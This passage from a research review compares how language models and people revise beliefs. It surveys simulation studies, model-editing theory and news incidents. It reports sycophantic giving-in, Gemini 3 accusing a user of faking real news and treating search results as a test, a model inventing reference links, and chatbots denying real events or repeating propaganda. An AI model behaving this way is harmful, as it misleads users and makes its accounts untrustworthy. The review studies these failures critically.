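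Agreement with the posters was slight, with a kappa between 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half the replies had succeeded, a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, but they made different kinds of mistake. The table gives the clearest example of each profile, with percentages worked out from the published error rates:

| Profile | Model | Successful replies rejected | Unsuccessful replies accepted |
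|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | GLM-4.7 | 62% | 27% |
| Receptive | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 75% |
| Neutral | MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | 44% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B were also resistant, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B were receptive. These profiles depended on the prompt. When it told the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became resistant. Gemini then rejected 76% of the successful replies and accepted only 17% of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster makes a model more likely to give in to whoever is arguing with it, as in sycophancy.

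People and models also responded to different features of the replies. Posters were somewhat more likely to award a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from their post's, while models favoured replies with more similar vocabulary. This suggests that the models, rather than the posters, favoured ideas that resembled the existing view, though shared words are a crude measure of how well an idea fits.

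A low kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do at this task. No one else played the posters in the study, and a stranger who knew only the post might not do much better than GPT-5.5. The labels are also imperfect, since a missing delta may mean that the poster never read the reply or changed their mind only after further discussion. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so their errors are not purely random.

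### Seeing what other people think

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with individual people, but the models had to produce each person's first rating themselves. In the original experiment, people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then change their own rating. Twelve open models simulated 341 of these people for three rounds each, using only each person's demographic details and personality scores.

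The models' first ratings were already unrealistic. One of the study's measures was the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.06 points apart, whereas the models were 0.28 to 1.40 points away from the people. The models trained to reason before answering rated the statements too low on average. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have imitated people poorly because they recognised the falsehoods.

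For individual people, the highest correlation between a model's first rating and the person's was 0.31, and changes in rating correlated only weakly. On average, people also changed their ratings less than the models did. Pohl and colleagues similarly found that people kept their ratings more often than models did.

Proma and colleagues conclude that models are more conformist than people. They measured how strongly the gap between a participant's first rating and the average of the other ratings shown correlated with the change from the participant's first rating to the second. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. But random answers can also produce a high correlation, because the first rating is subtracted in both quantities. If a model's two ratings and the others' average were all unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would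 still be about 0.5. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers more random, so some of their apparent conformity may be noise.

### Models that play students

Teachers and developers of tutoring software use language models as practice students. A good practice student has to keep a misconception until someone addresses it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether seven models do this in mathematics. One of their imaginary students subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and so calculates that 182 − 125 = 63. The model received the problem and the wrong answer, then one of three kinds of feedback:

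- Targeted feedback addressed the student's misconception, in this case the failure to borrow from the tens.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics.
- Generic feedback only stated that the answer was wrong.

On arithmetic problems with the basic prompt, the models switched to the correct answer this often:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic |
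|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |

Do and colleagues summarise such results in a score, F_T − ½(F_M + F_G), where the three terms are the rates at which answers change after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who always changed her answer after targeted feedback, and never after the other two kinds, would score 1. The models scored between 0 and 0.14, even when the prompt encouraged them to consider whether the feedback was relevant. Models that were better at mathematics were generally less selective, apparently because they solved the problem again at any hint of an error.

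No pupils took the test, so the researchers set the standard of selective change themselves. Real pupils who hear only that they are wrong sometimes find the mistake themselves. They also sometimes keep a misconception that a teacher has directly addressed, as some readers of refutation texts do, so a 96% success rate after targeted feedback may be as unrealistic as the other two. The prompt didn't tell the models which misconception they were supposed to have, so they had to infer it from the wrong answer.

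A model can depart from a simulated pupil's profile even when its prompt describes in detail what the pupil knows and misunderstands. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in which the model had departed from its assigned profile at least once. In a science task for ten-year-olds about identifying a mystery substance, 55% of the departures involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. When the researchers replayed such cases with GPT-5.3, it departed from the profile 22% of the time when given a single question and 33% to 47% of the time when also given the earlier conversation.

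Training a model to imitate students works better than prompting it to. Do and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on invented examples of students who changed their answers only after targeted feedback. This raised its score on the arithmetic problems by 0.56. The fine-tuned model imitates these students better, but it learned the pattern from demonstrations and may not have acquired a misconception.

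### Playing a person and answering for oneself

A model could simulate human revision well but revise its own answers quite differently, just as a teacher can predict exactly which mistake a pupil will make without being confused herself. A model could also simulate human revision poorly but revise its own answers much as people do. When a simulated student suddenly subtracts correctly, the model has dropped the role and used a method it could already use, rather than revised a belief about subtraction.

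In all the studies of Reddit users, political beliefs and students, the models played a person. Even with the first-person prompt on ChangeMyView, the model played the poster. The results are therefore evidence about how models simulate people. They don't show whether a model that loses an argument about its own answer behaves like a person in the same position.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compared the same human data with models playing the people and with models answering as themselves. People rated their confidence in a scientific or religious belief whose mechanism they couldn't explain, then rated it again after learning that a trusted expert called the mechanism "a mystery". Six models playing these people started with about the same confidence as they did. But people's confidence in the religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while the models'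 averages changed by between −0.25 and +0.09. When the models answered as themselves, their revision was hard to compare with people's because their confidence in the religious beliefs started so low, at 2.1 to 3.4, that it had little room to fall.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by using a simpler problem. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. People and two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. As groups, both people and models came close to Bayes' rule. But Claude was much more sensitive to the order of the questions. It was 100% certain in all 210 sessions where it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its typical answer was 95%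 when that question came last. People and models can therefore reach similar averages in different ways.

### Testing a scientific concept

Most of these studies concern opinions, such as how much someone likes penalty shootouts, which a person can change while rethinking little else. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with posters about equally well on questions of fact, value and policy, but changing one's mind about a factual claim on a debating forum is still different from revising a concept like force. The mathematical misconceptions are closer to conceptual change, though many are faulty procedures that a pupil can correct one at a time.

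A direct test would need people and models that start with the same scientific misconception. Such a match is hard to find because students often arrive with the wrong idea of force, while a model has usually learned the physicist's. One solution is to train the misconception into the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with algebra errors in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. Models learned an error only when trained on worked steps, and they then applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Including 25% correct examples in the training was enough to prevent this misapplication. However, a model trained this way would still lack the years of everyday experience that support a student's idea.

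A fairer comparison might give models the same kind of test that could measure how hard rebuilding is for people, using an invented theory that is new to both. More conclusions would depend on the theory for some participants than for others. All participants would then read the same evidence against the theory and for a rival. The models would answer as themselves, and they could learn the first theory from the prompt in one condition and through fine-tuning in another.

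Afterwards, people and models would rate how plausible the new theory was and answer questions about points that neither text had mentioned. People would take the test again some weeks later, and models would take it again in a new conversation without the texts. Repeating questions would show how much of each change was noise. If the theories about people also apply to models, both groups should resist the new theory more when more depends on the old one, and those who give up the old theory should change their answers to the related questions together.

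## Should language models revise beliefs as people do?

A language model that revised its claims exactly as people do would also make people's mistakes. It would keep reasoning from information after accepting that the information had been retracted, and it would follow a derivation in relativity while still assuming that time is absolute. Developers who want to borrow from people therefore need a standard other than human behaviour for choosing which habits to copy.

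### Habits worth copying

Clemente and colleagues make the most direct case for copying how people revise beliefs. They think that a model in training should, as people do, check whether new facts conflict with what it has already learned before it updates. It could ignore familiar facts, learn novel ones and hold back contradictory ones until the contradiction is resolved. Their classifiers could already sort facts this way, but Clemente and colleagues leave open how the model should then resolve a contradiction, which is the harder step.

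They also suggest keeping the old claim, since trying to overwrite it did so much damage in their experiments. People who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet remembered that it had been one and understood why the classification had changed. A model that kept both claims with their dates could explain a 1990s textbook as well as a current one.

Pluto is an easy case, though, because astronomers changed the definition of a planet and nobody had to admit that an observation was wrong. Vulcan, the planet that Le Verrier proposed, is harder because people believed in it for a time but it never existed. A model that labeled every replaced claim as formerly true would treat Vulcan as a planet that existed until Einstein explained Mercury's orbit. Clemente and colleagues also overstate how easily people revise beliefs when they write that humans update their knowledge "effortlessly". The speeded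 tests of scientific statements suggest that people often keep old ideas with nothing to remind them that the ideas are out of date.

A third habit is to demand more evidence for claims that would upset many other beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace this idea to the philosophers Quine and Ullian, who described a "web of beliefs" in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, though any belief can be given up. Bayes' rule already gives core beliefs some protection, since they usually have a lot of evidence behind them. It is less clear that they should get more. Suppose that accepting a false claim would make f answers wrong, and that rejecting a true one would leave t answers wrong. If the claim has probability p, accepting it leads to (1 − p)f wrong answers on average and rejecting it leads to pt, so a model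 should accept it when p is above f/(f + t). That threshold is 50% whether f and t are both 1, as they might be for an isolated fact, or both 100, as they might be for a central claim.

Centrality alone doesn't justify extra resistance, because wrongly keeping a central claim does as much damage as wrongly replacing it. The threshold for revision should rise only when wrongly replacing a claim would do more harm than wrongly keeping it. This is the case for changes to a model's weights, which reach every user and can be hard to undo. If wrongly replacing a claim were nine times as harmful, the model should wait until the new claim was 90% likely. Accepting a wrong claim in one conversation does less lasting harm, so a lower threshold makes sense there.

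### Where human resistance is a poor guide

Researchers developed most theories of conceptual change to explain how students learn or to help teachers. In a classroom, the teacher already knows the right answer and can use whatever makes it seem plausible to pupils. But a chatbot has to determine which of two claims is correct, and knowing what persuades people doesn't help much with that.

The 1982 theory by Posner and his co-authors is a partial exception, since it was meant to explain when replacing a concept is reasonable. But its definition of plausibility favours familiar ideas, which is a bigger problem for a language model than for most people. People learn a little every day, while a model's parametric knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. Much of what has happened since will fit badly with what the model learned, simply because it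 is new.

The effort of rebuilding is also a weaker reason for a model to delay than for a student. Hase and colleagues accept this reason in part. An agent that used all its computing power to keep its beliefs coherent would never get to its task, and they note that people sensibly stop thinking about a puzzling observation after a while. But a chatbot that can search the web may be able to check a surprising report in seconds, so it has less reason to rely on whether the report sounds likely.

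### What a Bayesian standard leaves open

Hase and colleagues instead use Bayesian reasoning as their standard. The usual argument for it is that a reasoner who follows the rules of probability can systematically beat others at predicting and betting. They apply the standard to model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question. They list twelve problems, several of which would arise in any attempt to say how a model should revise its beliefs.

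Rational conclusions depend on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple is evidence for it. That evidence is very weak if billions of objects remain unseen, but if the apple was the last unseen object and every raven so far was black, the claim is now certain. Two people who disagree about how many objects exist can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, nobody can call a model's response to a document irrational without first checking the model's background beliefs. According to Hase and colleagues, no earlier work on model editing had checked these.

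Other new information leaves the right conclusion undecided. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what probability a model should give to Obama being American. When a claim would change a great many beliefs, people struggle even to list the consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The standard is least helpful for these edits, which are the closest to conceptual change and the ones for which a developer would most want a standard.

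It is also unclear what an edit should change. A model can express 80% confidence that "Cowboy Carter" is Beyoncé's latest album by giving that answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80% sure. Changing the probability might not change what the model writes. A model trained on many people's writing may also reproduce different people's beliefs in different contexts. Training that rewards truthful, consistent answers pushes it towards a single view, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how far.

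To make the problem small enough to solve, they generated sentences about named people and places in a partly invented world, where some properties make others more likely. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is more likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. The Bayesian model gave them the exact probability of every related claim after an edit. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of the architecture school's graduates become architects, compared with 5% of a business school's. If an edit changes a woman's school from business to architecture, and the text never mentions her job, the probability that she is an architect should rise from 5% to 60%.

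The edited models did badly on such related claims, and their probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. This test is cleaner than most because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which claims follow from others, but it covers a narrow kind of revision. The Bayesian model already contains every concept it needs, so, like the logicians' theory, it can't set a standard for acquiring a new one.

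Ready-made models have followed Bayes' rule inconsistently. They came close to it on average in the hospital problem, but Gemma did not when an adviser disagreed with the model. Hase and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. The text a model learns to predict stays the same throughout training, so the model never has to revise a view as the world changes.

They also mention contrary evidence from fine-tuning experiments by Krasheninnikov and co-workers, in which models sometimes learned more from the data that would help them answer later questions, as if they gave reliable sources more weight. But in the experiments by Slocum's group, impressive names in the training documents made no clear difference. Perhaps a model learns to weigh sources only when this improves its predictions during training, and famous names did not help it do so. If so, developers could teach better updating by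 building training data in which a source's reliability helps with prediction. They would have to check that the skill carries over to other problems, since training models on one retraction task did little to improve their performance on others.

### The same book, three questions

A single rule for revision, human or Bayesian, may not suit language models, because how a model should treat a contradicting text depends on the task. Suppose a user uploads an astronomy book from 1995. If she asks how many planets the book lists, the model should answer nine, regardless of its own knowledge. If she asks how many planets there are, it should answer eight. If she asks why her son's schoolbook gives a different number, it should report both numbers and explain the new definition of a planet. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that contradictions barely affected copying but interfered with the other tasks,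 which suggests that the models they tested didn't keep these tasks separate.

The right response also depends on who wants the change. Hase and colleagues point out that editing experiments typically give a model a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or reason. A developer would want the model to accept any correction from a trusted source, however strange, but to resist a user who invents facts or an attacker who fine-tunes it to remove its safety training. Unless experimenters specify the situation, they can't judge whether the model should have accepted "London".

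Users are the authority on some subjects, including their own views. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well seven models keep track of a user's views over 10 to 50 sessions. If a user has read new research and changed her mind about a treatment, the model should update its record of what she thinks, but it shouldn't nudge her into changing her mind without evidence. The models that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting this kind of drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed genuine changes of view. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and because the test concerns the model's picture of the user, it provides little evidence about how a model revises its own claims. The results do suggest that one general tendency to accept or resist won't suit every subject.

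### Chatbots that rejected real news

A chatbot that judges new information mainly by how well it fits what it learned in training can reject information that is true. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, as Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported. The model had learned from data up to 2024 and at first had no internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It rejected Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025, and when he showed it news articles and images, it accused him of fabricating them. In his account, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it explained the "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake. It accepted the date and apologised only once it had access to live information.

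This resembles Gershman's account of how a theory can survive one anomaly after another. Every article reached Gemini through Karpathy, so Gemini could explain them all by assuming he was playing a trick, and more articles couldn't help. That assumption didn't explain search results in the same way, because they came from a source he didn't control. Gemini's suspicion wasn't absurd, since people do try to fool chatbots, but the date should have been easy to accept, because a model used after its training ends should expect the year to be later than the last one in its data.

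A more serious case followed on 3 January 2026, when the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened. According to its report, quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity, an AI search service. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* noted that Claude and Gemini got it right.

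ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, so it would have contained nothing about the raid whether or not the raid took place. The lack of any mention was therefore no evidence against the raid, but the question was some evidence for it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the capture has a probability of 1 in 1,000 given a model's old knowledge, and that people are 200 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did than if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the question raises the probability to about 17%. That is too low for the model to assert that Maduro has been captured and much too high to deny it, so it should search.

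Explanations of the failure differ. Marcus, a critic of current AI systems, blames the models, which he describes as stuck in the past and without a "stable, revisable" picture of the world. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026), by journalism researchers at the Tow Center, attributes the failure to the decision about whether to search. Searching is slow and expensive, so an automated system decides which questions need it. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly, although its developer had probably not retrained the model in between. Perplexity's spokesman said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so might have given it a weaker answer.

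The Tow Center's explanation fits the facts better, though the comparison isn't perfect. Marcus got a correct answer a few hours after Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. Nobody reported testing the same version at the same time with search on and off. The two explanations also overlap. If a system skips a search because the model appears to have the answer, the model's outdated knowledge blocks evidence that could correct it. A person does something similar when they dismiss a finding as irrelevant before considering whether it is plausible.

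Search access doesn't always change what a model treats as real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before answering. When asked who led the Department of War, the model found current news stories and reasoned that they suggested "alternate reality or satire", but then correctly named Pete Hegseth. In other cases it took search results for a simulation or a test of how it handled invented scenarios. It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* described the same habit three months earlier, reporting that the model treated a newsletter about recent events as fiction.

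Gemini's answers were consistent with having accepted the news, but its displayed reasoning suggested that it hadn't, much like the relativity tutor who said that moving rods shorten but thought that they only appeared to. The difference could matter in tasks that go beyond a single question. In the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of one of Google's coding tools complained that the model had offered references about a current war and then invented the links. The same user got working links from the ordinary Gemini website. These scattered reports come from people who noticed something odd, so they can't show how often models disbelieve real news.

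### Accepting planted stories

A model that believed everything it found would fail in the opposite way. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, compared with 18% a year before. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began to search the web for current topics. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half the overall increase came from answering more questions. The rest may have come from false stories that search brought in, or the questions they used to decline may have been harder.

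A later test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had better results. Reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots with web access. Half the questions assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they were less likely than ordinary search results to leave a story entirely unchallenged. These results can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's earlier figures because the questions were different.

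The failures show why fit with background knowledge is a weak filter. One false story claimed that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach its president. NewsGuard found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek repeated it from Russian state media and that Microsoft's Copilot took it from a fake news site. A model could reject the story as too surprising, but by that standard it would also reject the capture of Maduro. The important difference is who reported each event and whether anyone could confirm it independently. In NPR's test, ChatGPT made this check and wrote that the petition figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. The example supports Rescher's decision to base plausibility on sources.

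Checking sources can fail too. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. The chatbot mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models kept repeating false claims after it had written about them. Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that models do worse when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as they often are in the first hours after an event.

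Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually improve when asked to re-examine the evidence and sources. This resembles the reappraisal that helped pupils judge explanations of climate change. Such a request may be safer than the repeated questions in the retraction experiments, because it directs the model to the evidence.

### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from mistakes. In a later version, which the company cited to NPR, it asks the assistant to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. In an earlier version, it also told models not to be sycophantic, according to thezvi's summary in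 *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model needs rules about following evidence as well as rules against sycophancy, because instructions not to defer to users have also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

These rules are closer to the theories of Rescher and Bayes than to how people behave. They require attention to sources and honest doubt, and ChatGPT's flat denial of the raid on Venezuela showed neither. But a preference for strong scientific support is little help on the morning of a military raid, when there is no relevant science and only a few newspapers have reported it.

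Anthropic, which develops Claude, has dealt with the passage of time more directly. Its *System prompts* describes the instructions that its apps place at the start of every conversation, partly to supply recent information. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the instructions for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Each such statement corrects only one fact, so Anthropic would have to add another after the next surprising event.

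An older, more general instruction appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 3* (2024), the Russian version of its page of prompts for that model. It told Claude to discuss events "the way a highly informed individual in August 2023 would" when talking to someone from the current date. A reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* similarly proposed teaching models that search results will surprise them as much as they would surprise a person who had spent months in a cave. That person's attitude is worth copying because they would expect to have missed things and ask about them. They could still believe the first false story they heard, so a model with this attitude would also need to compare sources before repeating what it found.
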